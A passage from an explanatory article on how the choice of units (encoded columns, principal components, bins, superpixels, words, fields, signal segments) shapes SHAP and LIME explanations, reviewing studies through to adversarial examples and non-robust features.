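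*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) compares two ways to explain a categorical feature: adding up the Shapley values of its columns, or treating it as a single feature. The experiment used a random forest trained on four categorical features from US census data: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Across 5,000 people, the two approaches ranked the features differently in 10% of cases, though the authors warn that this share could be higher or lower with other data. For one person, education looked important under the first approach and unimportant under the second.

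Developers can avoid the problem by packaging the encoding step with the model, as described in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). The package accepts the original table and encodes each row before making a prediction. SHAP then treats occupation or race as a single feature, so there are no columns to add up afterwards. Grouping features also saves computation. According to Jullum and colleagues, sorting 50 features into five groups reduces it by a factor of more than ten trillion. They suggest that an explanation of a house price could use groups such as the house itself, luxury amenities and the surrounding area. However, a group can hide an individual feature that matters, and they admit there is no standard way to choose the groups.

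### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is harder to undo than one-hot encoding because each component is a weighted sum that can involve every column. Salih considers PCA less suitable than feature selection for explainable models in medicine. A component mixes features with different units, and each feature is spread over several components, so it is hard to tell what an important component means for any one feature.

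A small example shows how to get back to the original features. Let *a* be the number of rooms in a block and *b* the number of bedrooms, both standardised so that their averages are zero. PCA might replace them with

$$z_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The component *z*<sub>1</sub> measures overall size and *z*<sub>2</sub> measures how far rooms outnumber bedrooms, both relative to a typical block. Suppose the model is *f* = 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>, and a block has more rooms than average but fewer bedrooms, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Then *z*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *z*<sub>2</sub> is 1.41. If SHAP replaces unknown features without regard to the known ones, each feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its difference from its average. So *z*<sub>1</sub> contributes 0 and *z*<sub>2</sub> contributes 1.41.

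To get the contributions of rooms and bedrooms, the analyst writes the model in terms of the original features:

$$f=\frac{2(a+b)}{\sqrt2}+\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}=\frac{3a+b}{\sqrt2}\approx 2.12\,a+0.71\,b$$

Rooms contribute 2.12 and bedrooms −0.71, which again add up to 1.41. Splitting each component's contribution between the two features shows where these numbers come from:

| | Through *z*<sub>1</sub> | Through *z*<sub>2</sub> | Total |
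|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | +1.41 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| Bedrooms | −1.41 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 |

The overall size of the block contributes nothing, but only because two sizeable effects cancel out. This can't be seen from the component contributions alone, since a zero looks the same whether or not anything cancelled. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025) describes projecting the components' SHAP values back through the loadings, the numbers that define how much of each column goes into each component, and acknowledges that the result is only approximate. This shortcut fails because it can't account for the hidden cancellation. Here, it would give rooms +1 and bedrooms −1, which add up to 0 instead of 1.41, even though the model is as simple as it could be.

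The exact conversion uses the model's weights, and it works because one more unit of *z*<sub>1</sub> always adds 2 to the output. In a neural network, the effect of one more unit may depend on how large *z*<sub>1</sub> already is and on the value of *z*<sub>2</sub>, so there is no fixed weight to convert into weights for rooms and bedrooms. If the model squared *z*<sub>1</sub>, for example, the output would contain the product *ab*, which depends on both features. No formula can divide that product correctly between them using only the contributions of the components, so the analyst has to run the model again with rooms and bedrooms as the features.

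That is possible if the developer packages PCA with the model, as with one-hot encoding. The package takes rooms and bedrooms, computes the components and returns a prediction, so SHAP can vary rooms and bedrooms directly. This also works for non-linear models, and when the developer has discarded some components. So Salih's objection applies to an analyst who starts from the component contributions, but not to one who has the original columns and can run the whole pipeline.

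### When the readable features come last

A package of this kind needs readable features that the software can convert into the model's inputs. Sometimes the conversion runs the other way, because the model takes the raw columns and the readable features are summaries of them. SHAP and similar methods try out new combinations of the readable features, so the software then needs an inverse of the conversion to turn each combination into an input that the model accepts.

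PCA can be reversed if no component is discarded. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) uses this to interpret a random forest that detects rock glaciers, slow-moving masses of ice and debris, at 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes. Of the model's 46 features, 40 described the texture of satellite images, and most of these were strongly correlated. Forty separate plots of such features are hard to summarise in words, so Brenning plotted the model's predictions against the principal components of the texture features, converting each combination of components back into the original features before running the model.

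The main component was roughly an average of all the texture features and measured how strongly striped the ground looked. Higher values went with a higher predicted probability of a rock glacier. Another component distinguished ground without coherent, repeated stripes, where the model was less likely to predict a rock glacier. PCA made the explanation easier to read here, although it usually has a reputation for doing the opposite. It worked because someone who knew rock glaciers could name the components, though Brenning did not test whether other experts would understand them. Training the model on components from the start would have reduced its accuracy from 80.1% to 79.1%, and Brenning reports that the loss can be greater elsewhere.

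Many useful summaries have no inverse. A photograph can be summarised as "smiling, no hat", but these words don't determine its pixels. For such cases, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, propose a method that needs only the conversion from the model's features to the readable ones. It replaces the missing inverse with an estimate:

1. Take a sample of ordinary inputs and convert each one into readable form.
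2. Mix the readable values of the case to be explained with those of the sample, as SHAP normally does. The model can't make predictions for these mixtures.
3. Make similar mixtures of the model's own features, record the model's prediction for each, and convert them into readable form.
4. Estimate the prediction for each mixture from step 2 by averaging the predictions from step 3, with more weight on the mixtures that resemble it most.
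5. Use these estimates in place of real predictions to calculate the SHAP values.

Bitton and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with eight features, using principal components as a stand-in for the readable form. Because PCA has an inverse, the researchers could compare the results with ordinary SHAP values calculated through it. With a sample of 200 inputs, the average cosine similarity was 0.93, where 1 means that all the contributions are in the right proportions. Converting the SHAP values of the original features directly, much like the shortcut above, performed very poorly. When the researchers added a little random error to the conversion, the similarity fell to between 0.78 and 0.9. The test was fairly easy because the model was a logistic regression, which is close to linear.

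They then applied Latent SHAP to a neural network that predicts whether people would call a celebrity's face attractive. A separate network converted each photograph into 39 attributes, such as smiling or wearing heavy makeup. This time there were no correct SHAP values to compare with, so Bitton and colleagues instead point out that the contributions matched correlations in the data, where faces with heavy makeup were more often labelled attractive. This is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Latent SHAP estimates predictions from similar faces, so it would tend to reproduce such correlations whether the network responded to makeup or to something else these faces share. The results also depended on the sample. For one face, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh with a sample of 50 and dropped out of the top nine with a sample of 150.

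### How binning changes the answer

Rescaling a feature doesn't change its Shapley value because no information is lost, but binning loses information, for example by giving a 31-year-old and a 39-year-old the same value. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of binning on a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then divided age into 12 equally wide ranges and replaced each person's age with the median age in their range, without changing the model. The SHAP value of age for the same person fell to 0.37, and age became the fifth most important feature.

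Replacing a feature's exact value with a broad range can make the feature look less important. For example, a hypothetical applicant, Ann, is 30 and has been refused a loan. Most of the lender's other applicants are older, so her exact age is unusual and can account for much of the decision. If the explanation records only that she is under 50, which is true of nearly every applicant, that information hardly changes the expected prediction, and age looks unimportant.

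Grouping categories can have a similar effect. In a model that predicts who has public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues describe the model as fixed, but elsewhere they describe it as trained on the altered feature, so the model may have changed along with the explanation. A company could exploit this sensitivity to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature.

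It is unclear what a fixed model means here, because the ages it receives have changed. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) studies KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP that samples groups of features and ignores the known ones when filling in the rest. Patel proves that binning age in front of a fixed model gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model's prediction for a different person, who has the bin's representative age and is compared with people whose ages have been changed in the same way. When Patel sorted ages into three equally wide bins, everyone under about 41 became 29, so a 20-year-old received an explanation for a person nine years older. Seen this way, the SHAP explanations before and after binning don't contradict each other because they answer different questions, although the chart doesn't show that the question has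 changed.

Patel also measured the size of the effect, using a random forest trained on older US census data. The study covered 120 people and six ways of binning age, with three, five or ten bins. KernelSHAP uses random sampling, so its results vary a little from run to run. In all six conditions, binning changed the contribution of age by more than this variation, typically 2.4 to 59 times as much. But the ranking of features hardly changed, with a median correlation above 0.979 between the rankings before and after binning, and the top three features usually stayed the same. The model's decision changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people.

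This is a much smaller change than a fall from first place to fifth, partly because Hwang and colleagues chose that person as an illustration, whereas Patel reports medians. The way Hwang and colleagues counted features may also contribute. They report that age moved by as many as 20 places in experiments where they retrained the model. The dataset has only eight features, so this is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately, and a long list of small contributions gives a feature many more places to fall. Patel ranked 12 whole features. The two studies also used different data and models, so it is hard to say how often binning would change what a reader concludes. Anyone comparing two charts should at least check that both treat age the same way.

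LIME is not a safe alternative, because in Patel's tests it was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP from one run to the next. Binning changed LIME's weight for age by more than this run-to-run variation in only two of the six conditions, but that is weak evidence that LIME is less sensitive to binning, since the variation could easily conceal a real change.

### Inside or outside a range

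Patel had to switch off LIME's default binning of numerical features for this comparison. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the data. It then gives the feature a 1 if a value falls in the same range as the case to be explained, and a 0 otherwise. The explanation is a weight for a statement such as "median income between $30,000 and $40,000", which is easy to read. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, analyse what happens to the information in this conversion.

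Replacing an exact number with a range loses some information, as any binning does. Coding every other range as 0 loses more, because values far below the range and far above it are then treated as the same. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts $120,000 for poor blocks, $200,000 for middle-income ones and $280,000 for rich ones. LIME explains a middle-income block by comparing it with poor and rich ones. If its altered copies include as many poor blocks as rich ones, the average prediction for those two groups together is also $200,000, so LIME gives "middle income" a weight of zero even though income is the only feature the model uses.

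If there are three times as many poor copies as rich ones, the average for the others falls to $160,000 and the weight rises to $40,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Sokol and Flach work out the general solution for a linear explanation with two such features and find that the weights depend on how many copies fall in each region. They also find that, for a given set of copies, only the limits of the range around the explained case matter. Dividing the rest of the scale more finely makes no difference, because all of it becomes a 0. They warn that someone could use this to manipulate an explanation.

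Converting ones and zeros back to real values causes another problem. When LIME switches off a word in an email, it can delete the word, and the result is always the same. But a 0 for income means only "some other range", so to get a prediction, the software has to pick one of the other ranges at random and then a value within it. The same row of ones and zeros can therefore lead to very different predictions, which makes the explanation less stable. Sokol and Flach suggest generating the copies as ordinary rows of data, converting them to ones and zeros, and recording which row each came from, so that nothing has to be converted back. The drawback is that the software then has to make sure the rows are close to the case being explained, whereas switching features on and off produces related copies automatically.

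A more thorough remedy is to replace the linear explanation with a small decision tree, trained on the model's predictions for cases near the one being explained. The tree places its boundaries where the predictions change, whereas the usual ranges depend only on the distribution of the data and may span a point where the predictions change sharply. The tree can also treat low and high incomes differently, because it doesn't encode both as 0, and it can describe combinations such as a low income near the bay.

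Sokol and Flach compared trees with the usual quartile ranges on four public datasets about wine, breast cancer, house prices and diabetes. They measured how uniform the outcomes were within each method's regions. Trees generally reached the same uniformity with far fewer regions. For house prices, a tree with 80 regions did better than quartile ranges with 441, and for diabetes, a tree needed 224 regions, compared with 428 for quartile ranges.

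The comparison favours trees somewhat, because a tree's training aims at this kind of uniformity and the researchers measured it on the training data. They also used the true outcomes in the datasets instead of a model's predictions, so they did not directly test how well trees describe a model. They did not test the explanations with people either. An explanation with 80 regions would be too long to read in full, although a reader needs only the path that leads to one case. The boundaries may also be awkward. A tree might split income at $31,640 because the model's predictions change there, while an estate agent would think of cheap and expensive neighbourhoods. Rounding the figure to $30,000 would make it easier to remember but would put some blocks on the wrong side of the boundary.

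## Choosing the units of explanation for images, text and signals

Unlike income, a pixel has no meaning on its own. A reader would learn almost nothing from a list of the most important pixels in a photograph, or from a single reading in a heartbeat recording. Explaining a prediction from such data requires first grouping the inputs into larger units, and the grouping can affect the explanation more than the choice between LIME and SHAP.

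### LIME on a photograph

LIME explains a picture much as it explains an email, with patches in place of words. An algorithm first divides the picture into patches of adjoining, similar pixels, called superpixels, and each superpixel gets one entry in the list of ones and zeros. In each altered copy, the software covers the superpixels marked 0 with a plain colour. LIME then fits a linear model to the classifier's probabilities for these copies, with one weight for each superpixel. Copies that keep more of the picture count for more in the fit.

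Viewers see the patches with the highest weights. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of Google's Inception network, they showed at most ten patches and greyed out the rest. Each explanation took around ten minutes to produce in 2016.

Suppose a photograph of a husky has only three superpixels (the head, the body and the snow), and a classifier gives these invented probabilities for "husky":

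| | Body and snow visible | Only body visible | Only snow visible | Neither visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head visible | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Head masked | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

If all eight copies count equally, a superpixel's weight is the average probability when it is visible minus the average when it is masked. The head gets 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points, the body 20 and the snow 15.

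Now suppose the algorithm treats the head and body as one superpixel. Only four of the eight copies remain possible, and the weights become 70 for the dog and 10 for the snow. The snow's weight has fallen by a third, although the photograph and the classifier are the same. The snow made the most difference when the body was visible without the head, and the coarser division never produces that combination.

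### What a mask removes

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the software has to fill a patch with something rather than leave it out. LIME commonly uses the patch's average colour. Sokol and Flach show how badly this can work. A classifier gave an 83% probability that the dog in a photograph was an Eskimo dog. When they masked all but one segment, each with its own average colour, the probability fell only to 77%. With black masks, it fell to 9%.

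A patch of sky is nearly uniform in colour, so filling it with its average colour changes very little. If every patch in a photograph of a dog is filled this way, the result is a mosaic in which the dog is still recognisable. LIME then compares copies that all look much like the original, and a patch the classifier relies on heavily may get a low weight because the mask failed to hide it.

In a later version of this work, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) report slightly different probabilities for the dog: 84% for the original, 78% with average colours and 15% with black. Using a different random colour for each segment left the probability at 56%. They attribute this to the visible borders between segments, which still trace parts of the dog's outline.

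They then tested 11 ways of masking on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, dividing each photograph into between 5 and 40 segments. Masking with average colours changed the classifier's output less than any other method, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller, because small patches tend to be uniform. The other masks, including black, white, red and pink, all worked about equally well on average.

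Even a mask that changes the output a lot may be a poor one. A blue patch, for example, may hide part of the picture but also make the classifier more likely to predict water. Sokol and Flach accept that nobody knows how to choose a neutral colour. Filling the gap with a plausible background would be closer to what people mean by removing an object, but it is hard to automate and works best when each segment is a complete object.

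### Where to draw the boundaries

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated the steps of such methods and recombined them in over 300 ways. They tested each combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers, which required close to a billion predictions. To score an explanation, they gradually masked the picture twice, first starting from the least important pixels and then from the most important. If the explanation is good, the predicted probability stays high for longer in the first case and drops quickly in the second. The score is the average probability in the first case minus the average in the second.

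One study compared a plain grid of 49 squares with SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by position and colour. SLIC raised the average score from 15.0% to 17.4% with LIME's formula and from 14.6% to 17.5% with SHAP's. Switching between the two formulas changed the score by less than half a percentage point. The number of altered copies had a larger effect than either choice. With random masking, LIME's average score rose from 6.8% with 50 copies to 25.8% with several thousand.

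Pihlgren and Främling warn that nobody knows whether this score reflects how useful an explanation is to people. The score also relies on masking, so it has the same problem of choosing a colour.

In an earlier study, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared the patch LIME ranked as most important with the region a person had marked as relevant. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

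| Segmentation method | Average overlap with the marked region |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Tuning the settings of Quick-Shift, LIME's default, raised the overlap far more than switching to another algorithm afterwards would have. But Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, so scores near 1 are weak evidence of how the methods would do on new images. They expect Compact-Watershed, which makes small, even patches, to do worse where the relevant areas are large and irregular.

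Overlap with a person's marking is also a doubtful measure of an explanation. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, a faithful explanation would have highlighted the stain and scored close to zero.

Superpixel algorithms are particularly unsuitable for scanned documents, where colour is a poor guide to which parts belong together. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a standard collection of scanned pages and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

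| | Agreement between repeated runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The insertion test starts from a masked page, restores the regions in order of importance and averages the classifier's probability over these steps. The deletion test starts from the full page and masks the regions in the same order.

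Text boxes did best on three of the four measures, and Telnoff and colleagues conclude that the units should match the structure of the document. That is probably right, but some of the advantage of text boxes may come from having fewer units. The 4 × 4 grid gave the most consistent results, even though it ignores the text. It has only 16 regions, so LIME has few weights to estimate. When the researchers added ever finer grid cells to the text boxes, agreement between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.62, lower than with SLIC.

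The text boxes also leave out the blank parts of the page. When the researchers added the remaining space as one extra region, the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Blacking out the background of a white page changes the image drastically, and the text boxes may have scored well partly because they left the background out.

The better evidence for text boxes comes from a known flaw in the collection. Many of its pages carry identification codes that differ by type of document, and earlier studies found that classifiers use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. A code takes up very little of the page, so a superpixel tends to mix it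 with its surroundings.

An auditor who saw only the SLIC explanations would probably have missed the shortcut. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, since Telnoff and colleagues selected pages where text boxes had found the code and don't report how often SLIC found a code that text boxes missed. The problem is still serious in practice, because unsuitable units can hide the kind of fault that explanations are supposed to reveal.

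### Words, phrases and sentences

Text is easier to divide than images. Spaces separate the words, most words mean something by themselves, and a text classifier accepts inputs of any length, so the software can delete a word without having to fill the gap as it would in an image. Sokol and Flach consider text the most natural case for this kind of explanation.

Single words are still too small for some purposes. Suppose a classifier gives a review an 80% chance of being positive because it contains the phrase "not bad". Deleting "not" lowers the chance to 10%, deleting "bad" lowers it to 40%, and deleting both leaves 50%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The Shapley values are then:

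$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(40-50)+(80-10)\bigr]=30,\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(10-50)+(80-40)\bigr]=0$$

A chart of single words would show "not" as positive and "bad" as irrelevant. This is arithmetically correct, but hardly any reader would guess from it that the classifier had handled "not bad" sensibly. If "not bad" is one unit, the chart shows +30 for the phrase, which readers will understand immediately. Sokol and Flach suggest adding such word groups to the list of units, but someone then has to decide which words belong together, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the length of the text.

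Sentences are a suitable unit for explaining where in a passage a model's answer comes from. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, computed SHAP values for models that answer questions about a paragraph. They calculated the values for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and added them up by sentence. A chart with one bar per sentence is easy to read but can't show which words mattered. The summed values can also differ from those obtained by treating each sentence as one feature, for the same reason as with one-hot columns.

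### A table row inside a prompt

Language models can also classify table rows written out as text. The natural unit is then a field's name together with its value, rather than a token or a sentence. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, point out that "Age: 50" takes up four tokens. If software masks only the 5, the record may read "Age: 0" while still listing a job and a marital status. Any change in the model's output will then reflect the implausible record as well as the importance of age. If the software deletes "Age" and keeps the 50, the record no longer shows what the number refers to.

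TabSHAP therefore deletes the whole field, name and value together, and leaves the instructions around the record intact. For each group *S* of fields that it keeps, it compares the model's class probabilities with those for the full record:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}},P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical and ln 2 if they share no possible outcomes, so *v* falls from 1 to 0 as they move apart. A field's score is the average of *v* over the sampled groups that contain the field, minus the average over those that don't. The software then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to add up to 1.

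Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these scores have no sign, so a high score for age doesn't show whether age made the outcome more or less likely. The last step also gives the least important field a score of zero, even if the model uses it.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP with a fine-tuned language model on census and heart-disease records. Deleting fields in TabSHAP's order lowered the probability of the predicted class faster than deleting them at random. It also lowered it faster than using an order taken from XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, but that comparison is weak because XGBoost's order explains a different model. They did not compare whole fields with single tokens, so the case for whole fields rests on the argument about absurd records. That argument is good, but a simpler one is that even a perfectly accurate contribution for the digit 5 would be of no use to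 anyone.

### Shapes and rhythms in a signal

In Baer and colleagues' experiment with jagged lines, many people had trouble because a coloured band showed them where to look but not what to look for. Time-series researchers have tried to find units that people can name.

One approach uses shapelets, which are short stretches of a signal with a characteristic shape. *ShapeX* (2025) describes software that learns such shapes from the data, finds the parts of a new signal that match them, and calculates a Shapley value for each part. *INSHAPE* (2026) also explains predictions with unbroken stretches, on the grounds that scattered points are hard to interpret as a pattern. In heartbeat recordings, the stretches it found lined up with the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract. A cardiologist can name this spike and knows what an abnormally wide one means.

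Simpler methods cut the signal wherever its behaviour seems to change, and their settings matter as much as those of superpixel methods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) had to change a default setting of one algorithm because it returned the whole series as a single segment, which would have received the entire SHAP attribution.

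Some patterns have no particular place in the signal. Electricity demand rises and falls every day and every week, and a forecast may depend on these cycles more than on any one stretch of the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreqLens*, built a forecasting model that learns the main cycles in the data and reports each cycle's contribution, which equals its Shapley value. A weekly cycle is easy to understand, but a 31-hour cycle would be harder to interpret, and nothing in the method guarantees that the cycles it learns will have familiar lengths. The method also can't explain an existing forecasting model, because the explanation is part of its own model's design.

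### Where and what

Even well-chosen patches can mislead a viewer, because a highlighted patch has a colour, texture, shape and position, and the highlight doesn't show which of these the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues mention the extreme case of a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Every patch of such a photograph is sepia, so no choice of patches can explain the label.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets users outline an object in an image themselves, although people don't always pick the patches that prove most helpful. Users can then change the object's colour, shape or position and see how the prediction responds. In one photograph of a skin lesion, a classifier gave a 55% probability to melanocytic naevus (a common mole). After the researchers recoloured the lesion, the classifier gave 99.8% to a different harmless growth. When they enlarged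 the lesion instead, melanoma became the most likely class, at 53%.

A highlight over the lesion would have been correct throughout, but it would not have shown how much the colour mattered. Melanoma also became the most likely class when the researchers removed the hairs from the picture, which should not affect a diagnosis. These results come from one photograph, and the classifier was right in only 65% of cases across seven classes. Edited pictures can also look unnatural, which may explain part of the change.

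Most viewers don't run such experiments, and instead assume which property of the highlighted area the model used. Cinà and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans. The explanation highlights areas where fat has built up in the liver. The doctor knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and concludes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver, though the model may be responding to something else in the same area. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs and neglect evidence against them.

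### Testing for a semantic match

Cinà and colleagues propose that analysts write down their beliefs about a model and check them against many explanations instead of a few striking ones. They use the term "semantic match" for agreement between a human concept and the explanations.

The belief has to take the form "if A, then B", where A defines the cases it applies to and B describes what the explanation should look like in those cases. Suppose a model classifies pictures of roads as safe or dangerous, and an analyst believes that it uses zebra crossings when there are pedestrians. A could be that the picture contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, each with a box drawn around it. B could be that at least 80% of the total contribution falls inside the box around the crossing.

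An obvious check is to count how many of the pictures that meet A also meet B. Cinà and colleagues find this too crude, because it treats a share of 79% like a share of zero. They add two measures, both based on a reference picture that meets the hypothesis:

- *Coherence* is the median distance between the other explanations and the reference. For the crossing, the distance would be the difference between the two shares. A small median means that the explanations are alike.
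- *Discrimination* is the chance that a picture that meets the hypothesis is closer to the reference than one that doesn't. Statisticians call this number the AUC. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

For example, suppose the crossing's share is 85% in the reference picture and 95%, 88%, 80%, 60% and 20% in five others. The distances from the reference are 10, 3, 5, 25 and 65 percentage points, so the median is 10. The first three pictures meet the hypothesis and the last two don't. The AUC is 1 because the first three are all closer to the reference than the last two. A high AUC is expected here, since the same share determines both the distance and whether a picture meets the hypothesis. It doesn't mean that the hypothesis is true of most pictures.

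### What the test found

The first experiment used artificial data in which the effect of one feature, *x*<sub>1</sub>, reverses depending on a binary feature, *x*<sub>3</sub>. The hypothesis was that *x*<sub>1</sub> gets a positive contribution when it is negative and *x*<sub>3</sub> is 0. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was fairly large, at 0.20, because it included a third feature, *x*<sub>2</sub>, that was irrelevant to the hypothesis. Excluding *x*<sub>2</sub> reduced the median distance to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. How an analyst defines distance can therefore change the results considerably.

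In the second experiment, a network classified the only red shape in a picture as big or small compared with the other shapes, with 91.5% accuracy. Cinà and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the red shape receives at least 10% of the contribution and the opposing hypothesis that it receives less than 5%. Both had a high AUC, which confirms that AUC can't distinguish between them. The distances were more informative. They were small even when the reference was a picture in which the red shape received less than 5%, so its share must have been low in most pictures.

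The correct answer depends on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest. Together these usually received less than half of the total contribution, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious patterns. They may be right, but the low share could have other causes. When SHAP hides the largest shape, the second largest takes its place and becomes relevant to the answer. They also summed the absolute values of the contributions, so many tiny values across a large background could outweigh the shapes.

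The third experiment used ordinary photographs and a network that detects vehicles. With a reference that gave the vehicle at least 90% of the contribution, the median distance was about 45 percentage points, so a typical vehicle received roughly half. Cinà and colleagues see this as a sign that the network focuses on the right object. It would help to know how much of each photograph the vehicle fills, because if it fills half, contributions scattered at random would give much the same result.

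The question-answering models provide the most convincing result, because the researchers knew in advance what the test should show. They trained one model only on paragraphs with the answer in the first sentence, and another on paragraphs with answers spread throughout. The test distinguished the two models without examining their inner workings. The first sentence consistently received more than half of the contribution in the biased model, but usually only 10% to 20% in the other. When the answer was in the first sentence and both models got it right, that sentence received a large share in both.

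If the hypothesis about the zebra crossing held up in this way, the analyst would know that the contributions fall on the crossing in many pictures, not just in the few that looked convincing. This protects against confirmation bias. But the finding is about the explanations, and Cinà and colleagues, who tested only SHAP, acknowledge that it carries over to the model only if the explanations are faithful.

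Like a highlight, the box around the crossing marks only a location. A model that responds to any black and white stripes would pass the test as easily as one that distinguishes crossings from other striped things. To tell the two models apart, the analyst would have to check whether the predictions change for pictures of striped awnings, or of crossings with the paint worn away. This works only for properties the analyst can think of, and people cannot see some of the patterns that models use, whatever the size of the unit.

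## Predictive patterns that people cannot perceive

Ophthalmologists do no better than chance when they try to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Neural networks do much better. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians trained a network on 84,743 photographs. It was right in 86.5% of cases, and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from an outside eye clinic. The clinicians knew of no difference between male and female retinas that could explain the network's accuracy. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) reports that heat maps of an earlier network hadn't revealed what it was using either.

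Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describe a similar puzzle, in which networks recognise patients' self-reported race from scans. Nobody knows where the signal comes from. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* adds that radiologists do no better than chance at the same task, and that blurring the images or adding noise weakens the signal without removing it.

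A developer with good records can make standardised values and one-hot columns readable again, but no such records exist for these patterns. Somebody may still discover what distinguishes male from female retinas, and doctors could then learn to look for it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the more pessimistic claim that image classifiers routinely rely on patterns that people can't make sense of.

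### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a photograph looks. This is much broader than an input variable. In a task with two classes, let *y* be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and scale *f* so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if, for some positive number *ρ*,

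$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\cdot f(x)\bigr]\ge\rho$$

In words, *f* tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is robustly useful if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst permitted change *δ* to every input. For some positive *γ*,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma$$

Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes to *x*, which researchers usually limit to changes too small for people to notice. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

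An invented example shows how this can happen. A 32 × 32-pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 brightness values, here between 0 and 1. Suppose that dog pictures are 0.01 brighter than average at certain scattered positions and 0.01 darker at the others, and that cat pictures have the opposite pattern. Random variation of about 0.1 hides the pattern at any single position. But if the variation is independent across positions, a function that averages the pattern over the whole picture reduces the variation to about 0.0018. That function can tell dogs from cats almost perfectly, and its usefulness is 0.98.

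An adversary who can change each value by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, can replace the dog pattern with the cat pattern, which lowers the pattern's usefulness to −0.56. Furriness would remain useful, because such a small change can't make a dog look hairless.

Researchers call an altered input that fools a classifier in this way an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a famous one, an image of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people can't detect. Many researchers had regarded such mistakes as quirks of the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes manipulated non-robust features that also help classify ordinary photographs. If so, a new classifier should be able to learn from the changes alone.

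### Learning from labels that look wrong

Their main experiment had six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on photographs.
2. For each training photograph, pick a class at random.
3. Change the photograph very slightly, so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
4. Relabel the altered photograph with that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog may now have the label "ship".
5. Train a new classifier on the altered photographs and their new labels.
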